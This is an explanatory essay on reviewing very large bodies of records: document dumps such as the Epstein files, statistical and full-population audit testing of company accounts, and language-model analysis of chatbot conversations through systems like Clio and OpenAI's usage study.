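People disagree about whether the failures were deliberate. Columbia Journalism Review (2026) published the argument that no degree of incompetence could explain them, while Newsday reported that the department blamed technical and human error. Mistakes in both directions under a 30-day deadline suggest haste, but they don't rule out a decision to hold back particular records. *DOJ Can't Dodge Claim It Outed Epstein Victims' Private Info* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a California judge found it plausible that the government had exposed victims' details intentionally. That ruling only allows the survivors' claim to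 proceed. The reviewers' instructions and a log of who changed each decision and why would be better evidence of intent.

### Working through the material

A recipient should first save an untouched copy and inventory the files by type, date and source. Files on the Justice Department's website disappeared and reappeared, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*, so anyone without an early copy could not tell what had changed. The New York Times counted about three million pages of PDFs, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images, while the department had announced 180,000 images. The two may have counted differently, but comparing an inventory with the announced totals can expose missing material.

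Removing duplicates can shrink the task considerably. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe a search of the tobacco papers for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", where the industry trained its spokespeople. It returned 2,936 documents, of which 1,063 remained without duplicates. Exact matching is not enough for scanned paper, because two scans of one page produce different files. For the Epstein files, the Times gave each pair of pages a score:

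score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) ÷ 3

Text similarity compares the meaning of the words, and visual similarity compares patterns of light and dark. Each is 1 for identical pages. The Times treated pairs scoring 0.92 or more as duplicates, which requires the two similarities to add up to at least 1.76. From a sample of 400 pairs, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *Epstein Files Engine* that the method caught 86% of true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates.

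The method flagged about 630,000 pages as duplicates, so on these figures some 450,000 were not true duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues' example query leaves flagged pages out of the results. Some false matches were copies of the same page with different redactions, so one copy may reveal a name that the other hides. Grouping likely duplicates is therefore safer than dropping them.

Poor text recognition can hide a document from every later search, by either side. Newer software can often read scans that defeated older programs, and the receiver should start with the worst pages. Akselrad and Proctor argue that the most damning papers are often the hardest to read, because the company lawyers who screened the documents were more likely to miss illegible ones. They offer this as an observation and did not measure it, but their explanation is plausible.

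Software can cluster similar documents and list the people, places and dates in them. Clusters can reveal a series, such as a form filled in every month, and a missing month is worth asking about. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a volunteer who used AI to build this kind of index for more than 8,100 Epstein files from a congressional committee. Nguyen and colleagues mention ICIJ's Datashare platform, which extracts names from large leaks. Someone still has to merge entries for nicknames and misspellings, and separate people who share a name.

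Page numbers can show that something is missing. Lawyers stamp each page of a production with a number, and pages from earlier cases may also carry older stamps. If pages 102 and 103 of a new production carry the older numbers 502 and 505, the pages numbered 503 and 504 are missing. CBS News applied this method to the Epstein release in *Classified material missing from Epstein files, documents suggest*. Among about 4,500 images of cheques, 66 were missing. In an older sequence that appears on about 995,000 released pages, mostly emails, the gaps added up to 1.2 million pages.

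A gap does not show why someone removed a page. The department had told reviewers they could mark the earlier emails in a chain as duplicates if they had processed the last one. That could explain many of the missing emails, although CBS News found that plenty of duplicates remained. The rule can also lose evidence, since an earlier email may have an attachment or a side reply that the last one lacks.

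Once the collection is in order, the receiver can search for critical records using names, dates and theories of the case. The Times's tool used a language model to turn a reporter's question into database queries, which searched the files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines. It then listed what seemed new, with citations. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and it had contributed to at least 20 published articles. The Times told reporters to check every finding against the documents and not to trust the tool's statistics. INDRA automatically checks each quotation against the source text. Simpler methods can still work on a narrow question. *How We Covered the Epstein Files* (Patel, 2026) explains that the Harvard Crimson's 14 reporters used a list of search terms.

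If these steps fail, a party to a lawsuit can ask the court for help, preferably with figures. It might show that only 40 of 400 randomly chosen documents relate to any request, that 12,000 pages have no searchable text, and that 300 page numbers are missing. Judge Beeler required a "specific deficiency", and a list of gaps is closer to that than a count of documents. The party can then ask for load files, the source of each document, an explanation of the gaps and more time. A criminal defendant can ask prosecutors to share their index and identify any favourable evidence they know about.

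### Whether cheap machine reading ends the tactic

Language models have greatly reduced the cost of reading a document dump. Akselrad and Proctor estimate that running the roughly 150 million pages in one archive of industry documents through a commercial model would cost millions of dollars. If the total were $3 million, or two cents a page, a dump of three million pages would cost about $60,000. People reading a page a minute would need 50,000 hours to get through the same dump. A large company or newspaper can afford $60,000, but someone suing over a lost job may not be able to.

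People still have to check what the machine flags, and the number of false alarms grows with the size of the dump. If the other side pads a production of a million documents to 100 million, a scanner with the same error rate will raise about 100 times as many false alarms, and checking that would have taken a day will take about 100 days.

Padding has also become easier to produce, because language models can write text as well as read it. A party doesn't have to forge anything, since automatic meeting transcripts, AI-written drafts and the logs of AI agents pile up in the ordinary course of business, and a broad request may cover them all. Software can discard most duplicates and routine logs, so the padding that causes the most trouble, apart from text planted to mislead the review software, is material that closely resembles the evidence.

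A party can still hide evidence in handwriting, bad scans, photographs and recordings, or behind code words that only a few people understood. Foreign languages are a weaker excuse than they were, since a multilingual model could have done a first sort of the documents that the Justice Department's reviewers could not read. A party that wants to bury evidence now gains less from sending a million clean, searchable emails than from sending poor scans without metadata. Courts that already treat searchable files as usable are likely to become less sympathetic to complaints about volume alone, so the receiving party will need to show which records it cannot read or put in order.

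## Auditing company accounts: from every entry to samples to whole populations

Unlike the recipient of a document dump, an auditor can ask a company for almost any record and an explanation of it. In the nineteenth century, the auditor of a small business could check every ledger entry against a receipt or an invoice. Railways and large manufacturers recorded far too many transactions for that. In the 1895 London and General Bank case, Lord Justice Lindley remarked that business people in practice picked a few items haphazardly, checked them and assumed that similar ones were correct.

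Large companies also developed internal controls, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Auditors could test whether the controls worked and then check fewer transactions.

### From trusting managers to statistical samples

In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the Court of Appeal set out how far English auditors could rely on what managers told them. The mill's manager had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors took the figures from certificates he signed. They could have noticed the problem by adding the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracting the sales. The court still held that they were not liable, because an auditor was, in Lord Justice Lopes's words, "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and nothing had made them suspicious of the manager.

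A fraud at the American drug company McKesson & Robbins led auditors to look beyond a company's own papers. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented a trade in crude drugs and forged the paperwork with his brothers' help. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had found that the papers agreed with one another, but had not inspected the warehouses or written to the customers. The standards of the time did not require them to. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made both steps normal practice.

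A larger sample would not have helped in either case, since the auditors would have accepted more of the same false documents. But there was also no way to calculate how much error a haphazard sample might have missed. In the early 1960s Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, developed a sampling method that allowed auditors to calculate this. The American accounting profession issued a full standard on sampling in 1981, which the PCAOB later took over. The current version, AS 2315, still has an effective date of June 1983 and allows both statistical and non-statistical samples.

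### How much risk an auditor accepts

An audit opinion gives reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatements. To decide what is material, auditors often start with a rule of thumb such as 5% of annual profit before tax, which is $2 million for a company that earns $40 million. A smaller error can still be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

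Errors in several accounts can add up, so the auditor sets a smaller limit for each account, called its tolerable misstatement. This company's auditor might allow $1 million of misstatement in the amounts that customers owe.

The audit risk model helps the auditor decide how much testing an account needs:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

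Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and thinks the controls would catch half of all material misstatements. Detection risk can then be no more than 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%.

The PCAOB splits detection risk between the sample and other tests, such as comparing recorded sales with the tonnage shipped. If the other tests have a 30% chance of missing a misstatement, the sample can be allowed a 33% chance of missing it. The board describes this model as an aid to planning, not a complete formula.

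The percentages are the auditor's judgements, and a fraud can make several of them wrong at once. If the executives who run the controls are inventing sales, the controls may catch nothing. If they also invent the tonnage, the comparison will miss the fraud too. The auditor's real risk is then at least 33%, although the plan allowed for only 5%.

### Monetary-unit sampling

In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar in an account has the same chance of being selected, so a $20,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one. Suppose the company's books show that customers owe it $50 million, its book value. The auditor will tolerate a misstatement of $1 million and accept a 5% risk of passing the account when the true misstatement is larger. The factor for a 5% risk is 3.0, as in the rule of three.

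- interval = tolerable misstatement ÷ factor = $1,000,000 ÷ 3.0 = $333,333
- sample = book value ÷ interval = $50,000,000 ÷ $333,333 = 150

The auditor picks a random starting dollar within the first $333,333 and then selects every 333,333rd dollar after that down the list of invoices. Any invoice containing a selected dollar goes into the sample. An invoice of $333,333 or more is certain to be included, while one of $20,000 has a 6% chance.

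Now suppose that one sampled invoice, booked at $20,000, is worth only $15,000. It is overstated by 25%. Because each selected dollar represents an interval of $333,333, the auditor projects an error of 25% of that amount, or $83,333. The upper limit on the total overstatement, at 95% confidence, has three parts:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Limit if the sample had contained no errors | 3.0 × $333,333 | $1,000,000 |
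| Projected error | 25% × $333,333 | $83,333 |
| Extra allowance for uncertainty | 0.75 × $83,333 | $62,500 |
| Upper limit | | $1,145,833 |

The 0.75 comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. It gives a factor of 3.0 for a sample with no errors and about 4.75 for a sample with one. The difference is 1.75, of which 1 covers the projected error and 0.75 the extra uncertainty.

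The best estimate of the overstatement is only a twelfth of the tolerable amount, but the auditor cannot rule out an overstatement of up to about $1.15 million. An auditor using non-statistical sampling, who calculates no upper limit, has to judge whether the gap between the estimated and tolerable error is wide enough, and might accept the same result. In the PCAOB's example, a projected error of $10,000 against a tolerable $50,000 may give reasonable assurance that the risk is acceptably low.

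The sample of 150 left no room for error, because its limit was already $1 million with no errors found. A sample of 175 with the same faulty invoice would have given a limit of about $982,000. An auditor who expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger sample.

The auditor's next step depends on why the invoice was wrong. The company should correct the $5,000 error, but that doesn't fix any similar errors in the invoices nobody examined. If a clerk forgot a discount that applies to one group of customers, someone can check every invoice in that group. If the customer was invented, the auditor has to reconsider the rest of the audit too.

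The auditor can also extend the sample. If another 150 selections contained no more errors, the upper limit would fall to about $573,000. But as with repeated elusion tests, a second sample makes a materially wrong account more likely to pass by chance, so the sampling plan should allow for that risk. If doubt remains, the auditor can ask the company to review and correct the whole balance. An auditor who still cannot get enough evidence, or who concludes that the accounts are materially wrong, must qualify the opinion or give a more serious one.

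Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstatements but poor at finding understatements. An invoice that should read $100,000 but appears as $1,000 has a 0.3% chance of selection, and one missing from the books has none. The PCAOB advises auditors to look for omissions by sampling from a different source. Payments made after the year's end can reveal unrecorded purchases, and shipping documents can reveal unrecorded sales.

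### Testing every transaction again

Once companies kept their accounts in databases, auditors could use software to check every entry again. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), in which the PCAOB explains its latest rules on such software, describes tools that match approved purchase orders to invoices and payments for every item in an account. Many companies also check these against the record of goods received, to avoid paying for something that never arrived.

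Other tests look for suspicious journal entries, the individual postings that make up the ledger. Executives can change reported profit by entering an adjustment directly. The telephone company WorldCom did this before its collapse in 2002, moving billions of dollars of running costs into accounts for long-term assets. Auditors search for entries made by a senior executive, posted after the books had closed, or linking two accounts seldom used together.

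Software can combine such signs into an anomaly score. Suppose one entry in 50 dates from a weekend, one in 100 comes from a director and one in 200 is for an exact multiple of $100,000. If these features were independent, only one entry in a million would have all three. But directors often work weekends at the end of the year, when they also make large, rounded estimates. A score calculated as if the features were independent will therefore flag many ordinary entries.

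A test of every transaction is usually shallower than a test of a sample. An auditor with a sample of 150 invoices can read each contract, find the customer's signature on the delivery note and trace the payment, while matching software compares a few fields on each of 2 million invoices. The software eliminates sampling risk for those fields, but it cannot check whether a real person signed for real goods. Language models could make full-population tests less shallow by reading the contracts too. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says that one of the British regulator's worked examples covers an AI tool that reviews contracts to test when a company should record revenue.

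Automated tests create a backlog of exceptions, the items that fail. If 1% of 2 million invoices fail to match, someone has to explain 20,000. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 3,300 hours, compared with 25 hours for a sample of 150. Most exceptions will have innocent causes, such as a delivery in two parts or a change in the exchange rate.

Grouping exceptions by cause reduces the work. If 18,000 of the 20,000 seem to be split deliveries or currency differences, the auditor can test a sample from each group and study the other 2,000 individually. But a false invoice that looks like a split delivery may go unnoticed. Setting the software to ignore small differences has a similar drawback, because an employee who knows the limit can stay below it.

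### Rules for automated tests

The PCAOB adopted amendments on this kind of testing in June 2024, which it says apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that use the calendar year, the amendments first cover the 2026 accounts, which most auditors will sign in early 2027. AS 2315 still applies to samples, with a small change to its paragraph on non-sampling risk due on 15 December 2026.

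Under the amendments, auditors must determine whether the items they flag for investigation, separately or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls. According to the SEC notice, a test of a whole population may return "dozens or even hundreds" of such items. The board allows auditors to group items with a common cause, such as exchange rates, but warns that grouping may not suit unrelated items. When auditors test only selected items, they must consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement.

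Several people who commented on the draft asked whether auditors could sample the flagged items rather than examine them all, and whether a test that flagged nothing was enough on its own. The board declined to give a general answer to either question, but said that an auditor who matches invoiced quantities to shipped quantities may also need to examine documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders. That was sensible, because a perfect match between two of the company's own files is weak evidence if the same person can edit both.

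A new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information, such as bank data, that a company receives from others and passes to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), from the CAQ, which represents audit firms, complained that the paragraph was too unclear to apply. The board responded with a policy statement that September and worked examples in October.

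The amendments do not specifically address AI. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that board member George Botic invited suggestions for updating the standards to reflect the growing use of AI.

Many other countries use International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB published a draft revision of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, together with two related standards. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* describes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and more emphasis on the purpose of each test. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for the last quarter of 2027, so auditors will use the existing ISA 500 for some time.

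The board published its first guide to AI tools in November 2026. The guide explains existing duties and adds no new ones, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026).

### Whether the tools improve audits

Audit firms have adopted these tools without much evidence of how many misstatements they find. The six largest American networks had an average of about 18 data tools each in 2023, up from about 13 in 2018, according to the SEC notice. Fewer than 7% of those tools used AI, blockchain or software that automates routine clicks. Surveys found that auditors used data analysis mainly to identify risks, and less often as direct evidence that an account was right.

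The notice describes research on the effects as limited. It cites a 2020 Australian study by Michael Kend and Lan Anh Nguyen, which found that auditors spent less time on manual tasks and had more time for difficult judgements. It also cites experiments on how auditors respond to data tools, including one on false alarms, but cautions that these relied on hypothetical choices. PCAOB inspectors had found real audits in which the auditors failed to evaluate flagged items properly or to check that company data was reliable.

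The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, examined how Britain's six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools. The firms tested whether the tools worked as intended, but none formally measured their effect on audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing, and one firm set targets for use. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the paperwork that approved it.

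The FRC collected most of its evidence in 2024, and the technology has changed considerably since then. In March 2026 the regulator published guidance on generative AI and AI agents. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator and reports that the risks it covers include invented output and uncritical acceptance of results. Auditors remain responsible for their opinions whichever tools they use.

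KPMG went further in 2026 by running an experimental AI audit alongside a conventional one. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) describes how more than 100 agents gathered and analysed data for the audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies. The agents then drafted conclusions, which staff challenged before a partner approved them. KPMG did not rely on the experimental audit when it signed its real opinion.

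Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said the agents went "so much deeper" in several cases. In one area a person had to step in because an agent could not match a set of regulations to the company's documents. She also said few companies had data clean enough for this kind of audit.

A parallel audit is a good design because two teams examine the same accounts. But KPMG's reported claims are about the depth of the work and the quality of the questions, and the firm has an interest in selling AI audits. A stronger test would count the misstatements that only one team found and have someone independent decide which were real. Both teams could still miss the same fraud, so KPMG could also plant known errors in a copy of the accounts. It plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, which would be enough for it to publish a comparison.

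### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company, joined Germany's main share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020. It had reported €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that trustees supposedly held for it. Much of its reported profit came from payments that outside partners were said to process in countries where Wirecard had no licence.

When Wirecard's auditor, EY, checked with the two Philippine banks named in the documents, the banks said the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about money supposedly held there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

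Sampling was not the problem, because monetary-unit sampling would always have selected a balance of hundreds of millions of euros, which is far larger than any sampling interval. EY knew about the accounts and had documents for them.

Testing every entry would not have helped much either. Suppose a partner's statement shows €10 million in fees for a month, the ledger shows €10 million, and the trustee's letter shows that the balance rose by €10 million. Software that compares all three will report a perfect match, even if the same people invented every figure. False records may match better than genuine ones, which contain late payments and typing errors. Anomaly detection would also have worked poorly, because by then the invented business had been part of Wirecard's accounts for years.

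A suspicious reader could still have found grounds for doubt. Wirecard raised €1.4 billion in debt in 2019 while claiming to hold a large amount of cash. In April 2020, after a special investigation for the company, KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner business. But a reader with only Wirecard's files could not have shown whether the money existed.

### Asking someone outside the company

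An auditor can read a company's records to check whether they agree with one another. In an outside confirmation, the auditor asks a bank, customer or supplier whether its records match the company's. A forger inside the company can alter every file there but normally has no control over a bank's ledger.

That protection depends on the auditor controlling the whole exchange. The auditor finds the bank's address independently, sends the request without going through the company, and receives the reply directly. At the Italian dairy group Parmalat, the auditors' request went through the company's post room. The reply, supposedly from Bank of America, was a forgery that confirmed €3.95 billion in a non-existent account. Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after the bank disowned the letter.

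Paragraph .10A does not replace this step. An auditor can use it to check whether a company altered a bank file after receiving it, but a file that was already false when it arrived could pass. A separate PCAOB standard requires auditors to confirm cash with the institution that holds it, or otherwise obtain the information directly from that institution. The international board, the IAASB, is also revising ISA 505, its standard on confirmations, and aims to finish in early 2028.

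Convincing forgeries are becoming easier to make. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, Deloitte audit partner James Polson says that AI has increased the risk of falsified evidence. The head of another firm, MHA, had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. Even if such cases remain rare, easier forgery makes documents from a company's own files less reliable as evidence, but it affects replies sent directly by a bank much less.

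Confirmation has limits. A customer may sign without checking, or may be part of the fraud, as a trustee could be. The PCAOB points out that asking customers about the debts in a company's books will not reliably reveal debts that the company left out. Some figures, such as management's estimate of how many customers will fail to pay next year, have no outside record to check them against.

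## Studying millions of conversations with AI systems

Researchers who study how people use a chatbot often cannot read the conversations, because users tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to see. A language model then reads the conversations instead, and the researchers see only its totals and descriptions. They cannot check a doubtful result against the original conversations, whereas an auditor who doubts an invoice can read it or ask the customer whether the debt is real.

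By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and over 700 million people used it each week. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports these figures in its account of a study co-written by OpenAI staff. The figures cover only ChatGPT, and usage has probably grown since.

If each person took a minute to read a message and its reply, and worked for eight hours without a break, reading one day's messages within a day would take about 5.2 million people. Skimming at 12 seconds a message would still take just over a million.

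### How Clio works

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published one of the first detailed answers to this problem. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which Claude models sort conversations into groups, and analysts see only descriptions of the groups. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. A person spending a minute on each would need about 1,700 hours.

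Clio first extracts attributes, called facets, from each conversation. A simple program counts the turns, and a small language model answers questions such as what the user wanted. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, a user asks for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model condenses the request into one sentence.

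Other software then converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then groups the sentences. It starts with a chosen number of centres, k, and assigns each sentence to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The request for a caption joins other requests for captions, even if they share few words.

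A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each group and writes a title and a short description for it. Finally, Claude arranges the groups into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with perhaps ten subjects and work down to a thousand narrower ones. The video request falls under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which is part of a broader group on social media content.

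To protect privacy, Clio instructs the model to leave private information out of both the one-sentence summaries and the group descriptions. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that remained.

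Clio's developers could not easily apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result can reveal about any one person. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats to show that private details can leak through safeguards that lack such a guarantee.

### How accurate Clio is

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on real conversations that people read, and on conversations that Claude had invented.

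| Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| 100 random conversations | Summary was accurate | 93% |
| 100 conversations flagged as possibly harmful | Summary was accurate | 98% |
| 5,904 assignments to groups | Conversation clearly belonged | about 97% |
| 19,476 invented conversations on 20 ordinary subjects | Clio chose the right subject | 94% |
| 19,488 invented conversations on 18 harmful subjects | Clio chose the right subject | 84% |

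The invented conversations were spread evenly across 15 languages, and Clio did about equally well in each. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of Clio's weaker performance on harmful subjects to Claude's tendency to avoid writing about them, which made those test conversations worse.

Invented conversations have the same weakness as planted test records, because Claude was sorting text it had written itself. Each was also written to fit a single subject, unlike most real conversations. When people checked the summaries of real conversations, the most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests when the conversation was long. The researchers also gave Clio the list of subjects in advance, so the 94% does not show whether Clio would have come up with sensible subjects on its own.

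### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied about 1.1 million conversations drawn at random from between May 2024 and mid-2025. Software removed identifying details, and language models then classified each message by whether it concerned work, what it was about and what the user wanted. No one on the research team saw the messages.

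Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025.

The team could not read its own data, so it tested the classifiers against human labels on WildChat conversations. Their labels matched the human ones well on whether a message concerned work, less well on its topic, and poorly on whether the user seemed satisfied. The human labelers also disagreed with one another about satisfaction.

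Some confusion between topics need not affect the 80% finding, because a request for guidance mislabeled as a request for information still counts toward the combined total. The figure for any single topic is less reliable. The test also assumes that the classifiers work as well on ordinary ChatGPT conversations as they do on WildChat, and Anthropic has since found that this kind of assumption can fail.

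### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Annamalai and colleagues report that several AI companies now have systems like Clio. At least one newer design, URANIA, offers formal privacy guarantees. Anthropic has renamed its own system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside teams use the system in 2026. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations, and saw only categories and counts.

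The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. That share depends on Claude's judgement of what is consequential. Clio's 2024 accuracy figures do not support it, because they covered only questions about a conversation's topic, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out.

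The wording of a question can distort the answers. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. If only 5,000 of the 250,000 conversations contain a real problem, all 250,000 will still end up in groups that describe problems unless Claude has a "nothing notable" option. The descriptions can also be exaggerated, partly because Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice".

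The teams tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's normal traffic, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the real conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had misled Claude. It acknowledges that such errors "are hard to catch" because no one can read the conversations. Staff could suspect a problem with the Oxford results from the descriptions, but they could easily have missed a badly worded question that produced plausible descriptions.

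METR wanted to know how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. To check Claude's estimates, it compared them with the times recorded in an earlier study of software developers. The two were correlated, which shows that Claude can distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones, but the correlation would be just as high if Claude doubled every estimate.

Anthropic also asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results. The team identified nobody in two weeks, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the exercise assumed too weak an attacker.

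### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

In the copyright case against OpenAI, a court had to decide how far privacy should limit access to conversations. The news publishers had accepted a random sample of 20 million logs to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and OpenAI would remove identifying details from the sample. The publishers had first wanted 120 million logs, which would have exposed more users and cost more to prepare.

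OpenAI then argued that it should hand over only the relevant conversations. In a letter to the court dated 14 November 2025, it said it had offered weeks earlier to find them partly by n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles (OpenAI, 2025). This method finds exact copying but can miss a close paraphrase. The publishers would also have had to trust OpenAI's search, as a requesting party normally trusts the producing party's.

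On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, saying it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

She refused on 2 December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had raised no new facts and had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order, which restricts who may see them and for what purpose. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026. Applying a deferential test, he wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", the ABA Journal reports.

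Critics doubt that de-identification protects anyone. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can trace large parts of almost any "anonymized" collection back to individuals. Chat logs are especially vulnerable, because a user who describes a rare illness and a job at a village school may be identifiable without a name. The protective order therefore matters at least as much as removing names, and it works only if everyone with access obeys it.

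According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI said in a brief filed on 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances, so OpenAI can cite the low rate and the publishers can cite the large total. The count excludes paraphrases and does not show whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the articles.

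Microsoft, a co-defendant, has produced very different figures from 8.2 million conversations with its own assistant, Copilot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that an expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations, about one in 138, that shared at least 16 words with news content Copilot had drawn on. But all 8.2 million had been selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites. Microsoft argues that finding so few matches even in this sample strengthens its case, which the Times disputes. Sharing 16 words is also a much looser test than verbatim reproduction, so neither company's rate can be used to check the other's.

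The publishers have also challenged the evidence behind OpenAI's figure. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and for hiding, over two years, that it had tools to search their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. If conversations containing copied text were more likely to be deleted, even a large random sample of the surviving logs would understate the copying. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

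### Describing everyone and finding a few

An error rate that is harmless when describing all users can ruin a search for a few of them. Suppose a system sorts conversations into 20 subjects with 94% accuracy, as Clio did in the test on invented conversations, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the 19 wrong subjects.

| True share of conversations | Share the system would report |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 19.1% |
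| 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

The system's estimate of the largest subject's share is accurate enough for most purposes, but its estimate for the rarest subject is four times the true share. About three-quarters of the conversations it assigns to the rarest subject belong to other subjects. If that subject were weapons or fraud, these errors could lead a company to investigate innocent users.

Clio can find misuse that involves many accounts. It revealed a large group of conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups below a minimum size, so it could miss three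 people using Claude to plan an attack.

For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the size limits or the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations. Human review is needed because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, so most flags are likely to be false alarms.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers, by comparing the conversations they flagged with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal kinds of harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

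### Whether outside researchers should read samples

Having people read a small sample of conversations could settle questions that more machine reading cannot. To test the Stanford finding, someone could read 400 randomly chosen conversations from the 250,000. At a minute each, this would take less than seven hours, and the reader could estimate the share of consequential tasks to within five percentage points. Researchers could also use the sample to correct Claude's totals.

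There is good reason to use readers from outside Anthropic, because the company holds the data, chooses which studies to publish and has an interest in the results. Anthropic had people read 200 conversations to test Clio, so it can't object that no person should ever read one.

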